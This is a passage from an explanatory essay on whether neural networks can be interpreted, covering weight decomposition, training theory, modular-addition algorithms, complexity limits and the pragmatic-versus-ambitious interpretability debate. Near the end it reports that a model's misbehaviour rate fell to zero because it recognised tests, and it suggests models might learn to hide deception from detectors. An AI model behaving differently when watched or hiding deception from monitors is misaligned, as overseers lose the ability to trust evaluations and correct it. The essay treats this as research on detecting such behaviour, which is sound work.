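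They don't know how strict to make the requirement. If it is too weak, explanations of the model's behaviour on different inputs won't combine into an explanation of the whole model. If it is too strict, it can rule out explanations that seem correct, because the search can exploit faint interference from parts that are otherwise inactive. They suggest basing the choice on which changes people want to make to the model.

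Their diagrams of the princess sentence also omit the rule by which each piece influences later ones. They show how strong each influence is, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. Nanda and colleagues could write down the rule for modular addition, so their explanation covers pairs of numbers that nobody has examined. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how their pieces interact at the model's nonlinear steps.

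They also question which description should be short. Their method minimises the number and complexity of the pieces the model uses on each input, but they ultimately want a short description of the computation, including what happens when the pieces interact. A few pieces could interact in a very complicated way, so a short list of pieces is only a rough substitute. They have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. People who look for mechanisms therefore still have to decide what counts as simple, as Gauderis and colleagues had to with compression.

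### A larger model

It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried it on one weight matrix from Qwen-3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. To check whether the pieces had recognisable roles, they gave another language model four passages in which one piece was active and a fifth in which a different piece was active, and had it pick the odd one out. For pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, it was right 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

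Cao and colleagues' own method did much better, at 57%. It ties each piece to a recurring pattern in the model's activations, so the piece is active only when the pattern is present. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues check the final output of the whole model. Edits to the pieces were more precise too. When the researchers removed pieces to change one pattern, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that pattern as when they removed random pieces. For the earlier method, the figure was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

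This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to read the weights of large models, and it fits Olah's view that researchers must understand the activations before they can interpret the weights. But the result covers only one matrix. Cao and colleagues also left out the training conditions meant to keep pieces separable when others are removed, because these gave mixed or worse results. Their pieces are easier to recognise and edit, but have not been tested with the kind of search that overturned the six-piece account of the princess.

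## The view that the training process is what can be understood

Students can learn to understand the short programs that train networks to recognise objects or play the board game Go, but nobody can teach them the resulting weights in the same way. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, people understand neural networks best through the process that produces them. This training recipe consists of the architecture, the loss function, the learning rule and the source of the training data.

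Lillicrap and Kording don't rule out that someone might invent a language between raw weights and ordinary code in which programmers could write a strong Go-playing network without training it. ARC's researchers wrote the ten-weight network by hand, and GPT-6 Astra wrote a network that plays Breakout. But in 2019, Lillicrap and Kording could offer no such language for Go or for recognising photographs.

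### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Lillicrap and Kording use two games to explain why the weights might not have a short explanation. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. For Go, they assume 800 moves with 100 sensible options each, which makes 100^800 = 10^1600 games. Advice that ruled out half of them would leave 5 × 10^1599, so it would hardly help. People have long tried to condense good play into books, largely without success. Any short list of rules would leave out others that would still improve a player's game a good deal.

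The long tail of useful rules matters more than the number of games. The ten-weight network shows that the number of games can't be the whole reason, and the evidence for the long tail is that nobody has found a short list of useful rules.

Lillicrap and Kording also argue more generally that the world is full of facts that don't follow from any principle. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. Someone who doesn't know these things has to learn them one by one. If most of what a network stores is like this, a short description will leave most of it out. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people couldn't understand even the shrunken versions.

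Some neuroscientists hope to summarise the brain the way physicists summarise a gas, using temperature and pressure instead of tracking countless atoms. That works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable, but each brain cell may be unique, with a history that goes back to the animal's birth. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough summary could help to predict something like eye movements, but they don't think it could also do the brain's harder tasks. They advise neuroscientists, their main audience, to ask how the brain "learns to work" rather than how it works.

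The contrast between short code and long weights is slightly unfair, because the weights also depend heavily on the training data, which the code refers to but doesn't contain. Lillicrap and Kording recognise this, and say that one could read out every picture and label to another person without that person meaningfully understanding the whole.

### A mechanics of learning

Someone can also understand every line of the training code without knowing why it works so well. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that engineers still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error. For example, it is still unclear why learning rules that adapt their steps to different weights consistently beat plain gradient descent when training large language models.

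Simon and colleagues think a theory that answers such questions is emerging, and they call it learning mechanics. It would predict how training proceeds, how well the trained network performs, and broad statistics of its weights and internal representations. It would not try to predict everything, since a theory as detailed as the network it describes would be little use.

Supporters of this view already point to several results. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power law in computation, training data and network size. Engineers use these scaling laws to plan large training runs, though nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponents in advance. Another result is a rule for adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, as a network gets wider. With this rule, engineers can find a good value on a small network and use it on a large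 one.

A third result concerns the curvature of the loss. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss is ½λw², where λ measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope is λw, so a step with learning rate η changes w to

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

If η is 0.1 and λ is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, and w shrinks towards the minimum at zero. If λ is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, and w swings further away each time. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, which is 20 here. Real networks have many weights and a more complicated loss, but when researchers train them on all the data at once, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η, then stays close to it. Theorists can now explain that it stays there because, when the weights start to swing, the shape of the loss pushes them towards flatter regions.

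This prediction is accurate for the training of very different networks, but it contains no information about what any of them has learned. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology. They hope that training will help explain mechanisms much as evolution helps explain organs. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues had to assume that a language model uses only a few of its mechanisms on any one input, and a theory of training could predict when this assumption holds.

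Simon and colleagues agree with Lillicrap and Kording that much depends on the data, and they also want a theory of data. But they are more hopeful about finding one, because in many cases networks seem to learn from a small set of summary statistics. If this is generally true, the irregularity of the world may matter less than the balloon example suggests. Researchers don't yet know which statistics these are.

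### The Clock and the Pizza

If understanding the training process is enough, we should be able to predict what kind of algorithm a network will learn. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this by training small transformers on addition modulo 59 and varying how much each network could use attention. At an attention rate of 1 the network had ordinary attention, and at 0 it gave every position equal weight.

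With ordinary attention, the networks seemed to add two angles on a circle, the method that Nanda and colleagues had found and that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. With attention switched off, the networks still placed the numbers on a circle, but they appeared to take the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza.

The Pizza is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock face. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 o'clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on.

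The midpoint doesn't identify the sum when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock, 5 and 11 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, the centre, but the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 8. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it with a single circle, and 91.4% with three.

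The Clock needs multiplication, which attention makes possible, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU supplies easily because ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|. This would explain why networks without working attention use the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues found a fairly sharp boundary between the two methods, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock. Some networks near the boundary may combine both.

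Attention rate and width are part of the recipe, and someone who knows both can often predict the method, which partly supports Lillicrap and Kording. But the boundary applies only to networks that arrange the numbers in circles. By a strict test, only 34.31% of the one-layer networks did so, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyse later.

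### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the Clock and the Pizza follow the same general plan, as two programs can do the same search while storing their data differently.

The plan resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 meets both. According to McCracken and colleagues, each frequency in a network similarly makes a group of possible answers more likely, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups share. The groups have no sharp boundaries, so the plan also works for a prime modulus such as 59. The researchers proved that the number of frequencies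 a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their counts from trained networks fitted this well.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including Zhong and colleagues' two, and studied together all the neurons that share a frequency. Networks with and without working attention both arranged pairs of numbers on a disc, as the Pizza does. So did a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. Nanda and colleagues' network also has ordinary attention, so it may be closer to the Pizza than they thought.

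Evidence from hundreds of networks is stronger than evidence from a few examples, but it doesn't show that the two designs are identical. The researchers themselves found small, statistically significant differences between them, and one of the measures Zhong and colleagues used still separates many of the networks. The results also cover only modular addition.

If the two methods are versions of a single method, the training recipe can be used to predict more than seemed possible in 2023. But researchers found this out by analysing the insides of trained networks, and could not have learned it by reading the training code.

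### Running the training again

The general training method leaves out a lot about any one network, such as which lists Gross and colleagues' small transformer gets wrong. Finding that out from the training recipe would normally require training the network again and then testing it. If weights don't explain behaviour because we have to run them, the same objection applies to the recipe, which takes even more calculation.

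In some cases, though, we can predict a detail of the trained network without training it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons that add modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of 11 frequencies and ends up with only one. The frequencies grow at different speeds, and the one that remains is the one that starts out strong and has well-aligned incoming and outgoing weights. The paper proves this for a simplified version of training, mainly for networks that square numbers instead of applying ReLU.

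But to make this prediction we need the starting weights, which are as numerous as the trained ones and mean nothing to a human reader. If we know only that they were random, we can predict that each neuron will settle on one frequency, but not which one.

The starting weights can affect whether a network generalises at all. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) examines networks with about 12,000 weights and reports that individual random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random choices, can flip between generalising and failing to generalise. The numerical environment used for training also matters. Someone who knew only the architecture, the data and the learning rule could at best give the odds that a particular run would succeed.

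### What a recipe is good for

Lillicrap and Kording can reply that a training recipe is useful in ways that a list of weights isn't. They imagine giving a network trained on ImageNet to someone who has no idea how learning works. That person could use it for little beyond the task it already does. People who know how such networks learn can train new ones for other tasks and change the recipe on purpose.

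For example, in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer to add modulo 31, and found that the first hidden layer effectively used only about 154 of its neurons. They traced this to a competition within each neuron between the training signal, which keeps the neuron in use, and a standard penalty on large weights, which steadily shrinks it, so that neurons with a weak signal fade away.

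Based on this explanation, Sager and colleagues gave every neuron in the layer an equally strong signal, and the layer then effectively used about 254 neurons. The modified networks still used the same circular method. Their accuracy on new sums fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, but they coped better when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The original networks adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, largely by bringing their idle neurons into use.

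The result varied little across random seeds, and the same intervention spread the computation over more neurons in other tasks, including modular multiplication. Nobody could have learned this from the weights of one network, because those weights don't show what a different learning rule would have produced. Knowledge of training also helps people change an existing network. For instance, with enough examples, further training changed how Bushnaq and colleagues' model completes emoticons and caused fewer side effects than their hand edit.

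These are good reasons to study training, especially for people who build networks, but studying training helps less when someone has to decide whether to trust a particular network. Two networks trained with the same recipe can get different inputs wrong, and what they have in common can't explain the difference. The recipe also doesn't cover changes that people make after training. If someone altered one weight in a trained network, as in the faulty version of the ten-weight network, the training code and data would stay the same. To find the fault, we would have to test the network or examine its weights.

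## The view that a large network has no short, faithful explanation

A large network may have no explanation that a person can hold in mind, though people who look for a compression, a mechanism or a theory of training all hope to find one. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that researchers should stop expecting such an explanation.

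### A terabyte and a paragraph

The weights of the most advanced models fill terabytes. People can keep very little in mind at once, so Hendrycks and Hiscott suppose that a usable explanation would have to fit into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They doubt that a text this short could capture what the model does. If it could, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago.

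The network for modular addition has a short explanation, but it is consistent with this argument because adding two numbers and taking the remainder doesn't require a neural network.

A short summary of a large model might still describe its typical behaviour, but Hendrycks and Hiscott object that it would leave out edge cases, the unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer. They think much of a model's complexity is there to handle these cases, and that the dangers often lie in them. Similarly, "return the largest" does not describe what the small transformer does on the 17,000 lists it gets wrong.

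People who hold this view also think that interpretability has a poor record. In 2023, for example, researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, does one task. They found a group of components that seemed to be involved, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network, but some barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in several layers with random numbers.

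Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns on this work as "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that this is too harsh, because the discovery of components that copy earlier text led to better designs for another kind of language model. Even a poor record would show only that explanations are hard to find, and some could still exist.

The comparison of sizes is also weaker than it looks. An explanation doesn't have to fit into a paragraph, since people can understand medicine even though it takes years to learn. File size is also a bad measure of how complicated a function is, because we could add a thousand idle units to the ten-weight network without making it any harder to explain.

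### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should study neural networks the way meteorologists study weather without following every molecule of air, and the way most psychologists study people without adding up the contributions of individual neurons. In a complex system, huge numbers of parts interact, and the whole has properties that a few of the parts would not have. Models often behave much the same after someone removes an entire layer, which suggests to Hendrycks and Hiscott that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one of them.

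Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which takes patterns of activity across many neurons as its basic units. One simple version compares a model's activations on two prompts. Suppose three units have the activations (2, 0, 5) when the model answers honestly and (2, 3, 1) when it lies. The difference is (0, −3, 4). Researchers can look for this pattern on other prompts, add it to the activations to make the model more honest, or subtract it to make the model less honest. They don't need to know what any of the three units does. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using such methods to make models more honest, remove dangerous knowledge and improve resistance to adversarial attacks.

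The objection about edge cases applies here too, because a pattern that researchers find by comparing a few prompts may not mean the same thing on a very unusual prompt. Hendrycks and Hiscott can reply that they don't need a complete explanation, because they propose to choose safety goals and then measure and adjust how well the model meets them. Representation engineering is then a tool for controlling models, and someone may use it successfully without knowing why a model behaves as it does.

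### Predicting without running

A related worry is that a network's behaviour might be *computationally irreducible*, meaning that nobody can work out what it will do without going through every step the network itself goes through. By contrast, astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in the distant future without following every moment in between. Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, cites ecologists who think that ecosystems are often irreducible, and expects the same of advanced AI systems that act in complicated environments. If so, the most efficient way to predict what such a system will do is to run it in that exact environment.

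The claim that a network has no short explanation is different from the claim that nobody can predict its behaviour without running it. A few simple rules can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running them, so a network could have a short and complete explanation and still be predictable only by running it. Conversely, the table of all the small transformer's answers is very long, but a reader can look up any single answer immediately.

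Park accepts that rough predictions may be possible. Ecologists might not be able to predict which tree will fill a gap in a forest, but they can predict the forest's overall mix of species. Park worries, however, that such predictions cover very little. Biologists can explain why most species produce about as many males as females, for instance, but they can rarely make such precise predictions about other traits.

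A reader replied to Park that rough predictions might be the ones we need. We can't predict the moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, without running it, but we can predict that it will win. If researchers found that an unfamiliar network searches through possible moves and prefers winning positions, they could guess, without watching a game, that it plays well.

This reply seems right. Many questions about classes of inputs are of this kind, because they ask whether something ever happens rather than exactly what will happen each time. Park also argues from an analogy with ecosystems and brains, which gives some reason to expect irreducibility but doesn't prove it. The ten-weight network has a shortcut, since we can subtract one number from the other instead of running the network.

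### A shorter program is a different function

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, offers a mathematical version of the argument about size. Instead of the size of the weights file, Rao uses the Kolmogorov complexity K(f), which is the length of the shortest program that computes the function f. An explanation of f is another function, g, that approximates f and is simple enough for people to interpret. Rao's main theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g and f disagree on at least one input. The proof takes three lines, and doesn't need the constant if we measure both programs in the same language:

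1. Suppose that g has a shorter shortest program than f, but that g and f agree on every input.
2. Then g's shortest program also computes f.
3. So f has a program that is shorter than its shortest program, which is impossible.

Idle units no longer matter, because they don't change the shortest program. But the theorem doesn't establish how long an explanation must be compared with the weights. The short formula for the ten-weight network's logits is correct for every input, which is consistent with the theorem because the formula is itself a program for the same function. Nobody knows how long the shortest program for a large model is, and Chaitin's result means that even if we found that program, we usually couldn't prove it was the shortest.

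The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, but counting bits gives a stronger bound. We can turn g into f by adding a table of exceptions, and for the small transformer each exception takes 30 bits. If an explanation is 30,000 bits shorter than the network's shortest program, it must be wrong about at least roughly 1,000 input lists, because otherwise the explanation and its exceptions would together make a program shorter than the shortest one. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, since the more we shorten the explanation, the more cases it must get wrong.

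The same argument is much weaker for a language model. Identifying the prompt for each exception takes about 16,600 bits if prompts are 1,000 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Even if an explanation is a terabyte shorter than the model's shortest program, the argument shows only that it is wrong about roughly half a billion of the 10^5000 possible prompts. Those could be the dangerous prompts or gibberish that nobody will ever type.

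### Inputs that never occur

Suppose the small transformer only receives lists on which it returns the largest number. "Return the largest" then correctly describes every output it produces, even though its behaviour across all possible lists is more complicated.

Rao has a lemma that would rule this out, which is that any explanation with a lower Kolmogorov complexity than f has an average error above zero, even if some inputs never occur. To prove it, Rao imagines a second function that matches f on the inputs that occur and does something simple on the others. This function may have a shorter program than f. Rao thinks this leads to a contradiction, because we could add corrections for the inputs that never occur to the shorter program and get a description of f that is shorter than its shortest description.

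The last step is wrong because the corrections can take as many bits as the simpler function saved. For the small transformer, the corrections would be the 17,000 exceptions to "return the largest". Any description of these exceptions, together with "return the largest", is a program for the network, so the two combined can't be shorter than the network's shortest program. So there is no contradiction, and the lemma is false. The three-line proof is still correct because it is about functions that agree on every possible input.

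This matters in practice because the inputs a network receives are usually a tiny, unusual fraction of those it could receive. Rao makes a similar point later in the same paper. If a function changes smoothly, we can describe it roughly by dividing its inputs into small boxes and listing one output for each box. With 1,000 input numbers and ten divisions of each, that takes 10^1000 boxes. If the inputs that occur lie close to a surface with only ten dimensions, about 10^10 boxes may be enough. That list would still be too long for anyone to read, but the difference shows how much the size of the description depends on the input distribution.

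Explanations can also be short if they cover only a small range of inputs. A smooth function hardly changes close to any one input, so a single number describes it well there. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and one linear formula gives its exact output throughout each region. But a large network has so many regions that we might be able to explain its behaviour near any given input but not as a whole.

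Rao therefore recommends that regulators ask for explanations suited to a purpose, with a stated range of inputs and an acceptable level of error. An official who audits a lending model needs to know about different cases than a customer whose application it rejected. Rao also argues that no set of rules can require unlimited capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error together. The theorem doesn't quite establish this, because an explanation that is wrong somewhere might have only errors that are too small or too rare to matter.

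### What a complete explanation has to contain

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that takes into account how well the model performs and how complicated its task is. For an input x and the output y that people want, the limit involves three quantities:

- *Log-perplexity* is −log₂ Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y. It is 1 bit if this probability is 1/2 and 10 bits if it is 1/1,024, so a good model has a low log-perplexity.
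- The second quantity is the length, in bits, of a *completely faithful explanation*. This is a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability the model gives to every output, as precisely as we like. The text may cover just one input or all of them.
- *Conditional Kolmogorov complexity*, C(y | x), is the length of the shortest program that produces y when it is given x.

Taking averages over the inputs and outputs that occur, Suzuki and Wang prove that

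log-perplexity + length of explanation ≥ C(y | x),

apart from a constant and a term that grows only with the logarithm of the explanation's length.

A completely faithful explanation gives us the model's probabilities, which we can use to assign short codes to likely outputs. The code for an output y takes about as many bits as y's log-perplexity. Together, the explanation and this code let us produce y from the input x, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that does so.

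For example, suppose we give a model the names of 1,000 people and want their years of birth. If each person could have been born in any of 1,024 years, with no pattern, it takes 10 bits to specify each year and 10,000 bits to specify them all. If the model gives every correct year a probability of 1/2, its log-perplexity for the whole set is 1,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation must therefore contain roughly the other 9,000 bits, or about 1,300 characters. In effect, it has to contain most of the information about when these people were born.

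The limit is therefore demanding for a model that stores many unrelated facts. Lillicrap and Kording made a similar point informally with their example of balloons, and here the point follows from a theorem.

The limit is much weaker when we explain one response at a time. A program can always produce a response by printing it, so C(y | x) is never much more than the length of the response. If a chatbot replies with 300 words, the inequality doesn't require an explanation of that reply to be much longer than 300 words, which people can easily read.

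Suzuki and Wang conclude that when a model is good at a complicated task, people have to give up complete faithfulness to get an explanation they can understand. They advise researchers to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application, and governments to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

They acknowledge that nobody can calculate C(y | x) in practice for the tasks that language models do. If a short program could do these tasks well, the limit would not be an obstacle. They think such a program is unlikely to exist, because programs handled language poorly until people began to train large models. They leave to later research how short an explanation can be if it is nearly faithful, or faithful about only some of the model's behaviour.

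### Engines and blueprints

In both theorems, an explanation is a replacement for the network, from which we can calculate its outputs. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers who split a language model's weights into pieces, doesn't think interpretability researchers should be looking for that. Comparing networks to cars in an online discussion, he said he wanted a basic understanding of combustion engines, not a description of every plate and cable in a Toyota Corolla. He also didn't see the balance between the blueprint's length and its accuracy as a central issue.

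An account of combustion explains why a car moves, but nobody could rebuild the car from it. The theorems don't apply to such an account, because they limit only explanations that could replace the whole system. Similarly, the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z helps explain why the ten-weight network gets every pair right, although we can't calculate any outputs from the identity alone. If a model looks up all 1,000 birth years by the same method, we could explain the method without listing the years.

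A statement about a class of inputs can be both short and exact. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that certain aircraft collision-avoidance networks never advise "clear of conflict" in some dangerous situations. But such statements leave most of a network's behaviour undescribed.

Bushnaq's reply works only if large networks contain something like an engine. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the idea that AI systems reason by processes people can grasp as an assumption. They compare a model to a driver who can't explain choosing one parking space over the one next to it, because too many small influences contributed.

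Some recent evidence is more encouraging. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that individual neurons make more sense than most researchers had thought. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) describes one of his examples, a neuron in an image model that responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this as a sign that the network packs unrelated concepts into one neuron. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes, because it also responds to cats' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

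In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% of them have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is about 90%, though he counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the work is important but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

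Knowing what most neurons respond to is also far from knowing what they do together. Neel Nanda, who led the research on modular addition and now works at Google DeepMind, worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, the Hindustan Times reports. A neuron that seems harmless on its own could play a different role in combination with others. Edge cases would still be a problem, just as someone who understands combustion may not know why a particular car stalls when it rains.

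In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably finds problems such as a tendency to deceive people. He wanted Anthropic to be able to detect most problems in its models by 2027. He was optimistic partly because of an experiment in which one group deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and several other groups found it, some using interpretability tools. Researchers had also identified more than 30 million meaningful patterns of activity in one of Anthropic's models, although he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

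Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a real MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but can't trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron, so the comparison supports their own approach. They have a point, because finding most problems doesn't require a complete explanation of the model. But Amodei also suggested that people who could see inside models might be able to block every jailbreak, meaning every trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. That would require knowing something about all possible prompts, so a scan that usually works would not be enough.

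### Pragmatic and ambitious research

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would now work on whatever seemed most likely to make advanced AI safe, using the simplest methods that worked.

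The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few patterns from a large dictionary. This always lost some information. The researchers found ways to reduce the loss, but couldn't say what a smaller loss allowed them to do. They learned more by trying the method on practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers based on these patterns to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but the classifiers mostly didn't.

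They also gave reasons to think that complete explanations are still far off. One is that when researchers remove part of a model, other parts often make up for it. Another is that models now use tools and work through long chains of steps, which makes their behaviour more complicated than a single forward pass.

The team's favourite example of the pragmatic approach comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour, the rate had fallen to zero, but this was because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activity connected with this recognition, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The best pattern came from comparing a single pair of prompts, not from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers solved part of the problem without knowing much about how the model recognises a test.

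Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, disagrees with the move away from complete explanations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works again. If we don't know why a fix works, we don't know when it will stop working. Future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, so Gao wants knowledge that is likely to carry over to them.

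Gao also thinks that ambitious research has made measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together have over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in new models that it trained to have few connections, not yet in existing models. Gao admits that every current method still scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, and that fully understanding a network might not be possible.

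One reader replies to Gao, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott argue, that the world is full of detail, AI systems absorb a lot of it, and no person can hold it all in mind. Gao might respond that a person only needs to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it, which means dealing with all the detail again. If a probable answer is good enough, the reader sees little difference between ambitious and pragmatic research.

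This is a good objection to seeking certainty about everything, but it is less convincing for particular questions. For some questions about some networks, such as the aircraft networks, there are proofs that nothing in the rest of the network changes the answer. It is unclear how often anyone could find such a proof for a large model.

Another reader defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic tools may stop working once people rely on them. If developers train a model until a detector no longer finds deception, the model might learn to hide its deception. Someone who understands where the deception comes from has a better chance of removing its cause.

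The two positions overlap somewhat. The DeepMind team regards complete reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, and Gao also relies on practical tests of progress. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) see a possible bridge in models like those Gao's team trained, which are designed to be easier to understand. But the DeepMind team saw no sign that such methods would become efficient enough to use on the most capable models.

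For now, the pragmatic side is gaining support. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand models fully, was concentrating on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people need other ways to find out what they are doing. Another is that models have misbehaved in real situations, and people need to investigate why.

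These reasons are about urgency and don't depend on Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that a complete explanation is out of reach. The team also plans to study how models think at several levels of abstraction, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended than to analysing a network piece by piece.

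## What happened when every part of a system was known

Pragmatic and ambitious researchers disagree partly about how much they can understand about a system from full access to it. A puzzle network, an old computer chip and a tiny worm provide some evidence, because in each case people knew all or most of the parts and tried to work out from them what the system was doing.

### A network with a secret phrase

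The trading firm Jane Street published a neural network with all its weights and challenged readers to work out what it does. The firm suggested starting with the last two layers and gave one example input, "vegetable dog", which produces 0, as almost every other input does. Jane Street later described how one solver, a university student called Alex, found the answer.

Alex saw immediately that nobody had trained this network, because all its weights were whole numbers. The last two layers were also easy to read. They compare 16 numbers that the network has computed with 16 fixed numbers stored in its biases, which are constants that units add to their weighted sums. Each number is a byte, a whole number that normally lies between 0 and 255. If v is a computed byte and x is the stored one, the layers calculate

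ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

When v equals x, this is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. When v is larger by 3, it is 2 − 6 + 4 = 0, and when v is smaller, all three terms are zero. The final unit adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so its total is positive only if all 16 bytes match.

Alex now had to find an input that would produce those 16 bytes. He first translated the network into a list of constraints and ran a program to search for whole numbers that satisfied them all. When it didn't finish, he simplified the network. Many nodes only passed a number on to the next layer, so he merged them with their neighbours, and he combined nodes that had identical inputs. This reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the program still didn't finish.

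He then worked out the largest value each node could take and found that many nodes could only be 0 or 1. That let him switch to a SAT solver, a program for solving true-or-false puzzles like the ones Katz and colleagues turned into networks. The solver reduced the problem from 200,000 variables to 20,000 after a day, then made no further progress.

Alex made progress again when he thought about why someone would build this network. A person had designed it as a puzzle, so it had to be solvable, but apparently not by searching backwards from the output. That suggested a hash function, which scrambles an input of any length into a number of fixed size and is designed to be very hard to reverse. The widths of the layers also repeated exactly, in 32 blocks, and ChatGPT told him that common hash functions use 32 blocks. (The hash function he eventually identified, MD5, is usually described as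 having 64 steps, so this clue was weaker than it seemed.)

Alex tested the guess by typing in some text, calculating several common hashes of it with separate programs, and comparing them with the numbers reaching the second-to-last layer. Only the MD5 hash matched.

Alex had no proof that the network always computes MD5, and it gives the wrong result when the input is longer than 32 characters. He spent two days finding out why, matching the network's neurons to the variables in the MD5 algorithm. MD5 uses the length of the input in bits, which this network is meant to store in four bytes. A 48-character input has 384 bits, which is 128 + 1 × 256, so the four bytes should be 128, 1, 0 and 0. The network instead puts 384 in the first byte and 0 in the others.

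Jane Street told Alex that this was a mistake. The network's designers knew exactly what it was for, but they had been wrong about what it does on a whole class of inputs. Tests on short texts would never have revealed the error.

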